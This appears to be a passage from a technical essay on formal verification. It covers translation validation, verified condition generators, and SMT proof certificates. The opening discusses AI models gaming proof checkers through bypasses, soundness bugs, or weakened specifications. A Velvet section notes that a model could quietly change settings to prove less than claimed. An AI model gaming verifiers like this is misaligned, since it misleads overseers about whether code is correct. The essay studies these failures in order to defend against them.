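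Easy exploits also make harder ones difficult to notice. Suppose one attempt in 100 uses a bypass and one in ten million exploits an unknown soundness bug. Practically every invalid success is then a bypass. If a filter removes every bypass, the remaining invalid successes all come from the bug, and ten million attempts at a false goal have a 63% chance of producing at least one. We would therefore expect early evidence to consist mostly of bypasses, even if soundness bugs were going to be a serious problem later.

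Developers can largely solve the problem of bypasses once, because each tool has a limited number of features that allow them and a parser can find those features. They can also prevent weakened specifications if a person writes the specification and a tool checks that the model did not change it. If the model writes the specification, no list of forbidden features is enough, and someone has to judge what the specification means.

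Filters can have bugs too, and a filter whose failure would let a false claim through is part of the trusted base. When Philipp attacked his own system with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rules around them let defects through in six places. He fixed these gaps and repeated the tests.

Developers also need to fix a soundness bug only once, but they have to find it first. Suppose the trusted base has k bugs that a proof can reach, and each attempt has a small chance p of exploiting each one. Then e, the chance that an attempt exploits at least one bug, is roughly k × p, and the expected number of invalid successes in N attempts at a false goal is k × p × N. Cutting the number of bugs to a tenth therefore offsets ten times as many attempts.

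If bugs were proportional to lines of code, which is roughly true at best, replacing an SMT-based verifier with Lean's kernel would offset a 10- to 50-fold increase in searching, and replacing it with HOL Light's kernel would offset about a 1,000-fold increase. A lab could cancel these large gains by running more attempts or training a model that is better at finding bugs.

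## Checking each run of a verifier's front end

A lab that wants a smaller trusted base could replace Dafny or Verus with a prover with a kernel, but it would lose much of the automation. It could instead keep the verifier and check its translation after every run. This is called translation validation, and compiler researchers have used it since the 1990s.

### One theorem for each run

Suppose Boogie turns a procedure p into a formula F. Translation validation produces a machine-checked proof of the following theorem:

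if F is valid, then p is correct.

Here "correct" means that no execution of p fails an assert. To verify Boogie itself, one would have to prove a much more general theorem:

for every procedure p, if Boogie(p) is valid, then p is correct.

The general theorem is about Boogie's code, so proving it would require formalizing all of that code, and developers would have to update the proof whenever they changed the code. The theorem about one run mentions only p and F, so it doesn't matter how Boogie got from one to the other.

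Checking runs is enough because people only need assurance about the programs they have verified. If a bug makes Boogie produce a valid formula for an incorrect program, the theorem about that run is false, and a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof. If Boogie has a bug that doesn't affect the program being verified, the theorem is still true. Bugs in the code that writes the proof are also harmless, except in the part that copies p and F into the theorem's statement. The main drawback is that the proof can fail even when Boogie ran correctly, which leaves the user with an ordinary verdict and no certificate.

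A verifier's translation must keep every failing execution of the original program, whereas a compiled program should do only what its source program could do. Parthasarathy and colleagues point out that a verifier's translation deliberately allows more executions than the original program. The extra ones can only cause false alarms, like the execution that reached −5 when method M had no invariant.

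### How the Boogie certificates work

In 2021, Parthasarathy and colleagues modified Boogie to produce an Isabelle proof after each successful run. The proof covers the three main steps from program to formula: cutting loops, replacing assignments with assumptions (passification), and generating the verification condition. For each step, the proof shows that if the output is correct, so is the input. Together, these results show that the original program is correct if the verification condition is valid.

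Within each step, Isabelle first proves a lemma about each block of the program, and then combines these into theorems about all executions that start from a given block. The method M from earlier, which counts x down to 0, has four blocks before Boogie cuts its loop:

```
Start:  assume 100 <= x;  go to Head
Head:   assert 0 <= x;  go to Body or After
Body:   assume 0 < x;  x := x - 1;  go to Head
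After:  assume !(0 < x);  r := x;  assert r == 0;  stop
```

In the cut version from earlier, Head begins with "havoc x; assume 0 <= x", and Body ends by checking the invariant instead of jumping back to Head. The certificate has to show that if this cut program never fails, neither does the original, even though the original can go round the loop any number of times. The argument is by induction on the number of steps left in an execution:

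1. Suppose the original program is at Head with x ≥ 0. The havoc statement allows the cut program to be at Head with the same x.
2. The cut program never fails, so the original can't fail in After. It can't fail in Body either, and x ≥ 0 still holds when Body ends.
3. If the original returns to Head, it has fewer steps left, so the induction hypothesis says that it won't fail later.

Infinite executions cause no difficulty, because an execution that fails does so after finitely many steps. If Boogie omitted the havoc statement, step 1 would fail, because the cut program would always have x ≥ 100 at Head and couldn't match the original when x has reached 0.

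Loop cutting also shows why checking a run can be easier than verifying the translator. Boogie uses a graph algorithm to find where loops begin, and cutting a loop in the wrong place could be unsound. A proof about Boogie's code would need a theory of control-flow graphs. The certificate for a run doesn't need to define a loop, because its induction fails if Boogie picks the wrong block.

Passification replaces x := x − 1 with "assume x2 == x1 - 1". The certificate matches each state of the old program with a set of states of the new one, because x2 could have any value before this assumption. If x is 5, the set contains states with x1 = 5 and every possible value of x2. The assumption keeps only those with x2 = 4, and Isabelle has to prove that at least one state always remains. With the faulty renaming "assume x1 == x1 - 1", none would remain and the proof would fail.

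Isabelle could rule out such reuse by comparing sets of variables, but this was slow for large sets. Parthasarathy and colleagues instead number the variables so that those constrained later have higher numbers. Isabelle then compares only the highest number used so far with the lowest still to come.

For the last step, the lemma about each block is that if the block's weakest precondition holds, no execution fails in the block, and the weakest precondition of whichever block comes next holds afterwards. Isabelle must also connect the formula's symbols to the program. The formula begins with assumptions about types and functions, and implies nothing about the program unless they are true. The certificate therefore gives each symbol a concrete meaning and proves that Boogie's axioms about types hold under these meanings.

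### What the certificates cover

Parthasarathy and colleagues collected 100 programs from Boogie's test suite that used only supported features or could easily be rewritten to do so. Their tool produced certificates for 96. Two of the failures had simple causes, such as a clash of names, and the other two involved function calls that the tool didn't fully handle. The researchers wrote a new module and added or changed fewer than 250 lines of Boogie's existing code.

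In the researchers' tests on ten algorithms of 22 to 76 lines, the certificates were 41 to 89 times as long as the programs, and Isabelle took 19 to 53 seconds to check each one. This would be slow for a programmer who reruns the verifier after every edit, but the researchers intended certificates only for release versions. The same approach would suit a model that tries thousands of candidate proofs, since only the candidate that someone wants to use needs a certificate. But if the model trained on Boogie's unchecked verdicts, many of its final candidates might fail validation.

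The certificates leave out some important parts of Boogie:

- They don't support bit-vectors or maps. Maps are the more serious omission, because Dafny's translation uses one to represent the heap. A Boogie map can even take itself as an input, which is difficult to model in Isabelle.
- They start after Boogie has replaced each procedure call with an assert, a havoc and an assume. If Boogie forgot to havoc a variable that the call can change, the certificate would treat the faulty result as the original program.
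- They don't check that the axioms declared in the input program are consistent. If these contradict each other, every procedure counts as correct.

Because of the last omission, a contradiction in Dafny's axioms about sequences or sets would go undetected even with a valid Boogie certificate. Catching it requires validating the translation into Boogie as well.

### From Viper to Boogie

In *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024), Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues did this for Viper, a verification language that tools for Go, Java, Python and Rust use much as Dafny uses Boogie. They describe the result as the first formal soundness guarantee for a practical translation of this kind.

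Viper differs from Boogie mainly in how it treats memory. A program needs permission to use a memory location x.f, and permissions are fractions. Any positive amount allows reading, but writing requires the full amount, 1. When one method calls another, the caller gives up the permissions in the called method's precondition and receives those in the called method's postcondition. If the caller gives up all permission to x.f, the verifier must discard what it had established about the value there, because the called method may change it.

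Boogie has neither a heap nor permissions, so the translation from Viper represents each as a map. When a method gives up permissions, the Boogie code checks that the method has enough, subtracts them, and chooses an arbitrary new heap that agrees with the old one wherever some permission remains. Three lines of Viper can become 18 lines of Boogie, even in simplified form.

The certificate is based on a forward simulation. It defines when a Viper state and a Boogie state correspond, which includes having the same values and permissions. For each piece of Viper code, starting from corresponding states, Isabelle proves two claims:

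1. If a Viper execution succeeds, some Boogie execution succeeds and ends in a corresponding state.
2. If a Viper execution fails, some Boogie execution fails.

Soundness requires the second claim. The first makes it possible to combine proofs, because a failure in the tenth statement is only useful if a Boogie execution can get past the first nine. Suppose x.f is 5 before a call and the translation fails to choose a new heap. Viper allows an execution in which x.f becomes 6, but no Boogie execution corresponds to it, so Isabelle can't prove the first claim.

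Viper sometimes relies on a check made elsewhere, which complicates the certificate. A precondition such as 10 / x.f > 2 makes sense only if x.f isn't zero and the caller has permission to read it. Viper checks this once, when it verifies the called method, and omits the check at each call. The certificate therefore first shows that every method's specification makes sense, then uses this to show that each method is correct.

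The certificate must also give a meaning to every type and function in the generated Boogie program, and prove that the program's axioms hold under that meaning. No meaning can satisfy contradictory axioms, so a program that contains them cannot get a certificate. This closes the gap left by the Boogie certificates.

The tool produced a valid certificate for all 72 programs in the test:

| Source of the programs | Files | Mean lines of Viper | Mean lines of Boogie | Mean lines of proof | Mean seconds to check |
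|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viper's own tests | 34 | 33 | 298 | 1,719 | 34 |
| Gobra, a verifier for Go | 17 | 60 | 287 | 1,937 | 33 |
| VerCors, a verifier for Java | 18 | 63 | 332 | 2,930 | 43 |
| MPP, a tool that transforms Viper programs | 3 | 206 | 1,060 | 5,164 | 109 |
| All | 72 | 54 | 335 | 2,217 | 39 |

The slowest check took about four minutes. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers chose programs that used only the features they supported, and rewrote some by hand to make them fit. The supported part of Viper has no loops, which they expect to be easy to add. They also changed Viper's translation slightly, for example by switching off some simplifications of the Boogie code.

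A programmer can't yet combine a Viper certificate with a Boogie certificate to cover every step from Viper to the solver. Parthasarathy and colleagues write that this would require the Boogie certificates to support more of the language and more of Boogie's internal steps. They designed the method to work for Dafny too, but tested it only on Viper. Dafny's translation into Boogie is 17,200 lines long, about twice the length of Viper's.

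### The last step in Verus

Philipp validated the step in which Verus turns AIR, its counterpart to Boogie's language, into a query for Z3. AI agents wrote a semantics for AIR, which defines mathematically what its statements do, and a program that generates verification conditions. They proved in Isabelle that if a condition from this program is valid, no execution of the AIR code reaches a failing assertion. After each Verus run, the validator recomputes the condition and compares it with the query that Verus sent, ignoring differences in variable and label names. It does this without producing a new Isabelle proof.

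This amounts to running a second, verified condition generator. Verus's query must have the form the validator was built for, so a harmless improvement to Verus could make the comparison fail until someone updates the validator. Parthasarathy's approach is more flexible, since an Isabelle proof can often still work when the formula has a different form.

The validator accepted all 3,726 queries from Philipp's 20 packages. Validating them and checking Z3's answers took 1,345 seconds in total, less than the 1,405 seconds Verus took to verify the packages. However, 17 of the packages were Philipp's own examples and the other three were his checkers. He says the result is not an estimate of how much ordinary Verus code the tools would cover.

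A perfect acceptance rate also doesn't show that the validator is sound, since a program that accepted everything would have the same rate. Before Philipp's team of agents froze the AIR semantics, the semantics went through six reviews, each by an agent that hadn't seen the others' work, and failed four. The validator had reported full success every time.

Some of the reviewers' counterexamples involved false axioms that the semantics allowed, or variables confused with others of the same name. The fourth review produced a complete exploit, using a specially written symbol that the program reading the AIR code and the program checking Z3's reasoning split into parts differently. For example, if one program read a;b as a single name and the other treated the semicolon as the start of a comment, they would get two different formulas from the same text. In the exploit, the validator approved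 one reading and the checker approved the other, so a false proof passed both.

The agents changed the first program to use the same rules as the second, then compared the two on two million random or altered inputs and found no disagreements. In another test, the validator rejected all 36 deliberately corrupted translations. These rejections are better evidence of soundness than the 3,726 acceptances, although they cover only mistakes that somebody thought to try.

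Philipp later found that nothing required anyone to run the validator. The agents ran it because they were instructed to, but they had never validated the package for the SMT checker. The project now blocks any change to a checker unless every query has passed.

The validator's own trusted base includes 986 lines of Isabelle definitions for AIR, which a person has to review, and 547 lines of code that reads the input. Both are small compared with Verus or Z3, but the failed reviews suggest that even 986 lines are hard to get right. Philipp's theorem also gives no guarantee if the AIR program's background axioms contradict each other, a weakness the Boogie certificates share.

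### Why the source language needs a semantics

A certificate can establish that a program is correct only if someone has defined mathematically what the program does. Parthasarathy and colleagues had to write the first such definition in a proof assistant for much of Boogie, and later one for part of Viper. Philipp's validation starts at AIR because he had no semantics for the Rust code that Verus accepts. So it can't catch the three Verus bugs described earlier, which take effect before that point.

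Philipp indirectly tested the earlier steps by making 500 small changes to verified Rust code, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Of the 492 changed programs that compiled, Verus rejected 396, and none of the other 96 revealed a mistake in how Verus generates conditions. This is weak evidence that those steps are correct, because an arithmetic error in ordinary code is unlikely to trigger a bug involving an unusual recursive type.

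The tools that translate Go or Python into Viper have the same gap. According to *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers* (2026), existing research offers no practical way to prove that realistic front ends of this kind are sound.

A few projects start from a real programming language. *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast* (Wils and Jacobs, 2021) extends VeriFast, a verifier for C, to write a Rocq proof after each run. Its main example is a C program much like M, which counts down from 32,767 to 0. The proof uses the C semantics of CompCert, a verified compiler, and CompCert's own tools produce the copy of the program that the theorem describes. If VeriFast parsed the program incorrectly or got one of C's rules wrong, the proof should fail. But the extension supports only programs with a single function that takes no arguments.

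*Foundational VeriFast* (Jacobs, 2026) describes an early version of this approach for Rust. VeriFast records the main decisions it makes while verifying a program, and Rocq uses them to repeat the verification. The example program reverses a linked list using pointers that Rust's compiler can't check for safety.

This version relies on a new semantics of Rust that nobody has validated, and Jacobs already knows of one error in it. The semantics treats every local variable as existing until its function ends, but Rust can discard a variable earlier. If a program kept a pointer to a discarded variable and read from it, that would be a serious memory error, but this semantics treats the read as safe. VeriFast has the same error, so the certificate would wrongly support VeriFast's verdict. Jacobs plans to correct the error and then prove the semantics sound against other researchers' semantics.

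## Proving a verifier correct once, or building it inside a prover

Certificates require a new proof for every run of the verifier. An alternative is to prove once that a condition generator is correct for all programs. This is impractical for Boogie's existing C# code, but researchers can write a new generator inside a proof assistant, whose logic already defines what the generator does. Nezamabadi and colleagues did this for part of Dafny in the prover HOL4.

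### A condition generator with a proof

They first wrote a semantics as an interpreter, a function that takes a program state and a statement and returns the new state. HOL4 accepts such a function only if it always terminates, but a Dafny loop may run forever. The interpreter therefore has a clock, a number of ticks that falls by one at each method call and each time a loop tests its condition. If no ticks are left, the interpreter reports a timeout. The loop in the earlier method M tests its condition 101 times when x starts at 100, so it finishes if the clock starts at 101 or more. An infinite loop times out wherever the clock starts.

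The main theorem is:

if every method's precondition implies the weakest precondition of its body, then every method started in a state that satisfies its precondition will terminate without an error, in a state that satisfies its postcondition.

Here "terminate" means that some number of ticks is enough.

Recursive calls could make the proof circular, so Nezamabadi and colleagues used induction on an order with two parts, a method's level and its "decreases" quantity. Methods that call each other share a level, and a call within a level must make the "decreases" quantity smaller. Any other call goes to a lower level, so no chain of calls can continue forever.

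The generator also avoids the renaming step that is so easy to get wrong in Boogie. Suppose a program runs b := a + a and then x := b + b + b, and the condition afterwards is x < c. Substitution gives a + a + a + a + a + a < c, and a few more lines like these would make the formula enormous. The verified generator instead produces:

let b = a + a in (let x = b + b + b in x < c)

This grows only as fast as the program.

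The same semantics supports a verified compiler from Dafny to CakeML, the language whose verified compiler Candle also uses. The compiler turns loops into recursive functions and early returns into exceptions. Its correctness theorem covers only programs that terminate without an error, but the condition generator's theorem guarantees that verified programs do, so the compiler's theorem applies to them. Nezamabadi and colleagues compiled and ran 18 examples.

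The researchers completed every step for McCarthy's 91 function. HOL4 computed the verification conditions, and they proved them using its decision procedure for integers. The final theorem is that the compiled CakeML function meets the original specification. For a method that swaps two array elements, they proved the conditions but didn't carry the result over to CakeML. They didn't attempt the conditions for linear search or for a loop that adds the numbers up to n, because proving conditions by hand doesn't scale. They hope to connect the generator to SMT solvers later. For now, the generator has a far smaller trusted base than Dafny but lacks the automation people choose Dafny for.

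The subset covers integers, Booleans, strings, arrays, loops and mutually recursive methods. It leaves out objects, algebraic data types and functions used as values. The soundness bugs in Dafny's release notes mostly involved features outside the subset, such as constructors and opaque blocks, so the hardest parts of the front end probably remain to be done.

The semantics also departs from the Dafny reference by filling a new array with a default value instead of arbitrary values. This is harmless with the verified compiler, which follows the same semantics, but a program whose proof relies on the default could misbehave if someone built it with a compiler that left other values in the array.

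### A proof about Verus's rules

VerusBelt, by Hance and colleagues, covers Verus's type rules rather than its condition generator. It defines what each Verus type means in terms of memory. For example, one of Verus's special pointers and its matching permission together amount to a Box, Rust's type for a pointer that owns the value it points to. Reading and writing with the pair is therefore as safe as with a Box. VerusBelt also proves similar results for the more complicated types that programmers use to build locks and other shared data structures.

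A proof like this can expose a mistake in a verifier's design, such as the time-travel paradox, but not a mistake in its code. Hance and colleagues translated the specifications of Verus's operations into Rocq by hand, and a few of the translations differ slightly from the originals. Their model also keeps proof-only objects in the program as values of size zero, whereas Verus erases them before compilation. An earlier proof by Verus's developers covers erasure, but for a much simpler language. The three soundness bugs that Philipp knew of are all in Verus's code, so VerusBelt doesn't rule out any of them.

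| Theorem | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Boogie certificate | one run of the tool that people use | other runs, and Dafny's translation into Boogie |
| Verified Dafny generator | every program in a subset of Dafny | the rest of Dafny, and the Boogie-based verifier that people use |
| VerusBelt | the rules for Verus's types, in an idealized language | the code that applies the rules, erasure and the solvers |

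### Building a verifier from Lean programs

If a verifier is a library inside a prover, the tool people use can be the same one that was proved correct. *Foundational Multi-Modal Program Verifiers* (Gladshtein, Pîrlea and colleagues, 2026) describes Loom, a Lean library for building such verifiers. The programs they check are Lean programs with a more familiar syntax, so Lean already defines what the programs do.

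One of their examples withdraws money with the line balance := balance − amount. Loom treats this as a function that takes the old balance b to the new balance b − amount. To get the weakest precondition for a postcondition Q, it applies Q to the function's output, which gives Q(b − amount). If Q states that the new balance plus the amount equals the old balance, the verification condition is (b − amount) + amount = b, which is true. (The balance is an integer here, so it can go below zero.)

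Programs can also throw exceptions, run forever or choose values arbitrarily. For each such effect, a developer defines how to turn a computation that returns an assertion into a condition on the starting state, and proves two laws:

1. A computation that only returns the assertion p gives the condition p.
2. If one way of ending a program gives a condition at least as strong as another, the same is true of the conditions for the whole program.

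Loom then derives a condition generator and a Lean proof that it is sound. The rule wp(S ; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q)) is a theorem in Loom, whereas Boogie's users have to trust that its C# code follows the rule. F\*, a language with SMT-based verification, also lets users prove such reasoning rules sound, but a trusted part of its compiler generates the conditions.

*Velvet*, by Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues, describes a Dafny-style verifier built on Loom. The verifier's theorems depend on settings that are easy to overlook. By default, a program that never terminates satisfies every postcondition. In one example, a program computes integer square roots using a loop that adds 1 to i. Deleting the line that adds 1 makes the loop run forever, but the proof still succeeds, and would even if the postcondition were "false". A one-line option makes Velvet require termination, as Dafny does. For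 programs that choose a value arbitrarily, another option determines whether the postcondition must hold for every possible choice or for just one. A model that could change these options might prove much less than it appeared to, so whoever writes the specification should also fix the settings.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes Velvet as a verifier that need not be trusted. This is true of its condition generator, but Velvet can also send conditions to an SMT solver, cvc5 by default, and it currently accepts the answers without checking them. The Lean-SMT library could reconstruct the proofs instead. Users can also avoid the solver by proving a condition with Lean's tactics, by hand or with an AI prover.

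Gladshtein and colleagues tested Velvet on 27 programs with loops, averaging 23 lines each, and only one needed the solver, cvc5. Lean's grind tactic proved the conditions for the others, sometimes with extra lemmas. Velvet and Dafny each verified 21 of the programs automatically and needed manual help with the same six. Velvet took 3.67 times as long as Dafny on average, but it proved the conditions for all but two programs in under three seconds.

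On the six harder programs, Velvet's proofs were about a fifth as long as Dafny's, mainly because Lean's libraries already contained the necessary lemmas. These results are encouraging for small algorithms, but the programs were chosen by hand. Velvet also doesn't support shared mutable memory, so unlike Verus, it can't handle a doubly linked list with several references to the same node.

A verified generator doesn't help with a faulty description of the system. Using Veil, another verifier built on Loom, Gladshtein and colleagues verified an existing model of a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. They then ran random simulations and found that one of the protocol's steps never happened, because it had a requirement that was always false. The safety proof was valid, but for a protocol that could never take that step. They corrected the model and proved it safe again.

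### Verifying Rust in Rocq

*Bringing Foundational Verification to Real-World Rust Code* (Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues, 2026) describes RefinedRust, a verifier for existing Rust code, including code that uses raw pointers. The programmer adds specifications and loop invariants to the source. A front end translates the program into Radium, a model of Rust in Rocq, and automated tactics work through the code step by step. The programmer proves whatever the tactics can't, and Rocq's kernel checks the whole proof. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the manual part was two lines.

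Verus relies on Rust's type checker to rule out harmful sharing of memory, but RefinedRust proves memory safety itself. Its users still have to trust three things:

- the front end that translates Rust into Radium
- Radium's accuracy as a model of Rust
- the part of the Rust compiler that decides which implementation of a trait each call uses

Gäher and colleagues expect most front-end mistakes to cause type errors in Rocq and so make verification fail. Trusting the compiler's choice of implementation is also less risky than it sounds, because the compiler makes the same choice when it builds the program, so the verified code matches the running code. Radium seems the greater worry, since such a model can support a wrong verdict, as the error Jacobs found in his own semantics of Rust shows.

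RefinedRust's checks are slow. They took between 12 seconds and more than ten minutes on seven examples in ordinary safe Rust, while Creusot, an SMT-based verifier for Rust, took less than eight seconds on each. However, the comparison also revealed a false assumption in Creusot. Rust's growable arrays crash the program if they exceed a maximum size, but Creusot's assumed specifications leave out this limit for convenience. RefinedRust required extra preconditions to exclude such crashes. Gäher and colleagues note that a program would typically run out of memory before the difference mattered.

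They also verified about 600 lines of the memory management code in ACE, IBM's firmware for isolating virtual machines from each other. This took 317 lines of specification, about 1,350 lines of supporting definitions and 1,455 lines of proof. The work uncovered two bugs that people had missed when inspecting the code to write the specifications. One was an incorrect bounds check that attackers couldn't exploit at the time, but later changes could have turned it into a vulnerability.

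### Translating Rust into Lean

Aeneas and Hax take a simpler approach, translating Rust functions into Lean functions that people or models can reason about like any others. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used both on cryptographic code. Each function Aeneas produces returns a value, a failure such as an overflow, or a marker for non-termination. One translated function performs 13 arithmetic operations on 64-bit numbers modulo a prime p. Klaus and colleagues proved that it computes the intended formula and that no operation overflows, provided that p² ≤ 2⁶⁴ − 1 and every input is less than p.

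They call Lean's kernel the trust boundary of their pipeline because it rechecks every proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. But the kernel checks only statements about the Lean version of the program, so a conclusion about the Rust program also requires trusting the translator, Aeneas or Hax. Aeneas in turn depends on Rust's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that restricts sharing. The proof for one of the eight targets, a 32-bit addition with carry, used bv_decide, which usually adds an axiom for the result of compiled code.

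The translated program sometimes differs from the one in use. Aeneas couldn't translate the original version of the 13-operation function, which works for many number types, so Klaus and colleagues rewrote it for 64-bit integers only. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but Lean can't confirm this because it has no translation of the original.

Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) examined Hax's 35-phase translation engine and identified three kinds of mismatch between Rust programs and their F\* translations. In one kind, the engine's transformations distort security-relevant details. Some of these mismatches may not affect the Lean output, and Klaus and colleagues used Hax only for simple functions with bounded loops, where they consider it reliable.

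Hax's developers acknowledge similar limits in other verified code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* warns that proofs about the company's F\* cryptographic library aren't an unconditional proof about the deployed program, because users also have to trust F\*, two compilers and any unverified libraries.

Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues explain in *hax* that Hax can translate the same Rust code for several provers, since different provers suit different goals. Agreement between those provers would be weak evidence that the translation is right, because a mistake in the shared part of Hax would affect all of them.

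## Replaying solver proofs in a kernel or verified checker

A verified condition generator still leaves the SMT solver in the trusted base. The solver no longer has to be trusted if it writes a certificate and a simpler program checks every step.

### A certificate for four clauses

SAT solvers produce the simplest certificates, like the earlier one for six clauses. An even smaller example has four clauses, and each of the four ways to set x and y makes one of them false:

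```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

Philipp uses this example to explain LRAT, a widely used certificate format for SAT solvers. If x is variable 1 and y is variable 2, the complete LRAT certificate is:

```
5   1 0   1 2 0
6   0   5 3 4 0
```

Each line contains the number of a new clause, the clause itself, and a hint that lists the earlier clauses needed to check it. One 0 ends the clause and another ends the hint. Line 5 adds the clause "x" with the hint 1, 2. Line 6 adds the empty clause with the hint 5, 3, 4.

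To check line 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. Line 6 needs no assumption. Clause 5 makes x true and clause 3 then makes y true, which makes clause 4 false.

An LRAT checker can be very simple because the proof includes hints that identify the clauses it needs. A checker for the related DRAT format has to search for those clauses because DRAT proofs lack the hints. Philipp's specification of LRAT in Isabelle is 26 lines long, not counting the code that reads the files.

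Verified checkers for these certificates can also be fast. Lammich's checker, verified in Isabelle, is as fast as lrat-trim, a highly optimized unverified checker. Philipp's checker, verified with Verus, matches lrat-trim on one processor thread, and on eight threads it takes 38% of lrat-trim's time. It can use several threads because the order of the checks doesn't matter. Line 6 relies on clause 5, but the checker can check line 6 first, as long as line 5 eventually passes.

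### Adding equality

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver, which treats every basic statement as a true-or-false variable and ignores its meaning. Suppose the query contains the assertions a = b, p(a) and not p(b). To the SAT solver these are three unrelated variables, and it can satisfy the query by making the first two true and p(b) false. The rest of the SMT solver has to rule this out by adding clauses that are true because of what equality means. Leaving out two steps that only deal with the word "not", Philipp's certificate for this query is:

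```
1.  a = b                                      assertion
2.  p(a)                                       assertion
3.  not p(b)                                   assertion
4.  not (a = b) or (p(a) = p(b))               congruence
5.  not (p(a) = p(b)) or not p(a) or p(b)      meaning of "="
6.  (empty clause)                             from 1, 2, 4, 5, 3
```

Congruence is the rule that a function gives equal results for equal inputs. To check line 4, the checker confirms that p(a) and p(b) use the same function and that line 4 has a = b as its condition. It then checks line 6 exactly as in LRAT. Lines 1 and 4 give p(a) = p(b), lines 2 and 5 then give p(b), and line 3 is then false.

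A solver may combine several such steps in one clause. In *Sundance*, a paper about an SMT solver designed for program verifiers, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) give an example in which e = u, e = g(f(a)) and a = b imply g(f(b)) = u. The derivation uses congruence twice, first to get f(a) = f(b) and then to get g(f(a)) = g(f(b)). Philipp's certificates spell out such derivations so that the checker doesn't have to find them.

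### Why SMT certificates are harder

Real queries need several other kinds of reasoning. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, a Verus function goes through an array a and maintains an upper bound, ub, on the elements it has seen. The loop invariant is that a[j] ≤ ub for every j below i. The function then looks at a[i] and replaces ub with the larger of ub and a[i], which we can call new. Verus must show that a[j] ≤ new for every j below i + 1. The solver can refute the opposite as follows:

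1. If the claim is false, some index k below i + 1 has a[k] > new.
2. If k is below i, the invariant gives a[k] ≤ ub, and ub ≤ new, which is a contradiction.
3. Otherwise k is at least i and below i + 1. Since k is an integer, k = i.
4. By congruence a[k] = a[i], and a[i] ≤ new, which is also a contradiction.

Step 1 introduces the name k for an object that must exist if the negated claim is true. The checker must check that the name is new. Otherwise, a certificate could use the same name c for an even number and an odd number, and derive a contradiction from the true statements that an even number exists and that an odd number exists.

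Step 2 applies a "for every" statement to one particular value. Finding that value is hard for a solver because there are infinitely many to try, and the original query, with Verus's background axioms, is about 6,000 lines long. Checking the step is easy because the checker only has to replace j with k in the invariant and compare the results, so a certificate saves a great deal of work.

Arithmetic is similar if the certificate contains enough detail. Suppose a query asserts x + 2y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1. The certificate can give the multipliers 1, 1 and 2 for these inequalities. Multiplying the last two by 1 and 2 and adding them gives x + 2y ≥ 4, which contradicts the first. This method treats the variables as real numbers, so integers need additional rounding steps, such as replacing x > 0 with x ≥ 1.

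Preprocessing causes more trouble because a solver simplifies the query in many ways before searching, and the certificate has to justify each change. The certificate format of the solver cvc5 has more than 662 rules. According to *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver*, a paper on how cvc5 produces proofs, SMT solvers historically had to turn off many important techniques to produce proofs, and those proofs left out so much detail that they were hard to check.

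SMT certificates also can't use one kind of step that LRAT allows, which adds a clause that doesn't follow from the others but leaves a solvable formula solvable. Suppose p stands for x > 0, q stands for x < 0, and no other clause mentions either. Adding p and then q is harmless in a SAT problem, because both variables can be true. But no number is both positive and negative, so in an SMT certificate these two steps could refute a query that has a solution. Philipp's format excludes this kind of step.

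### Rebuilding the proof in Isabelle or Lean

Proof replay turns each step of a certificate into a theorem that has gone through a prover's kernel. Isabelle users mostly encounter it through Sledgehammer, a tool that selects potentially useful lemmas and sends them to external provers along with the current goal. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues, in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL*, describe how this works when the external prover is an SMT solver:

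1. Isabelle negates the goal and translates it, together with the lemmas, into a query.
2. The solver answers "unsatisfiable" and returns a certificate.
3. Isabelle checks that the certificate's assumptions match the formulas it sent.
4. For each step, Isabelle calls a function written for that rule, which proves the step as an Isabelle theorem.

As with any Isabelle tactic, a bug in one of these functions can't produce a false theorem.

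The certificates are in a format called Alethe, which grew out of the solver veriT's own format. Alethe has 103 rules and covers quantifiers, uninterpreted functions and linear arithmetic. *Alethe* (2021) calls the format mature, but Lachnitt and colleagues had considerable difficulty making cvc5 produce it. Isabelle's code lacked some of the rules and in places relied on veriT's conventions. Some of cvc5's rules also had no counterpart in Alethe. For instance, cvc5 can conclude B from A and "A implies B" in one step, which takes a combination of other rules in Alethe.

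Lean-SMT does the same job for Lean using cvc5's own format. According to Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Lean-SMT*, it supports about 200 of the format's rules. For 163 of them, the developers proved a matching Lean theorem in advance. One such theorem is:

x·y ≤ b·x + a·y − a·b if and only if (x ≤ a and y ≥ b) or (x ≥ a and y ≤ b).

This is true because the inequality's left side minus its right side equals (x − a)(y − b). Rules that add up any number of inequalities are too varied for one convenient theorem, so Lean-SMT uses short programs to build a proof for each case. It handles five rules by reflection, including one that compares polynomials.

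Lean-SMT also has to handle the fact that SMT solvers assume every type has at least one value, while Lean allows empty types. A solver may therefore reason that if every value of a type has some property, then at least one value has it, which is false for an empty type. The replay then fails unless Lean can show that the type isn't empty.

A related Lean tool, QuerySMT, uses cvc5's certificate only for hints about preprocessing and theory reasoning. It uses these hints to write an ordinary Lean proof script, which users can rerun later without the solver (*Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction*, 2026).

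### Verified and external checkers

SMTCoq, a tool for Rocq, uses reflection instead of replay, with a checker that its developers proved correct. Whenever a certificate format changes, someone has to extend the correctness proof, and SMTCoq can check veriT's proofs only from versions up to 2016. Mohamed and colleagues chose replay partly for this reason and partly because Lean evaluates programs inside proofs more slowly than Rocq does.

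An ordinary program can also check certificates outside any prover. Carcara, written in Rust, checks proofs in the Alethe format, and Ethos, written in C++, checks proofs in cvc5's format. Neither checker is verified, so using either one adds it to the trusted base, but both are far smaller than a solver. Carcara has about 6,500 lines of checking code. Its developers have used it to find incorrect proofs from veriT.

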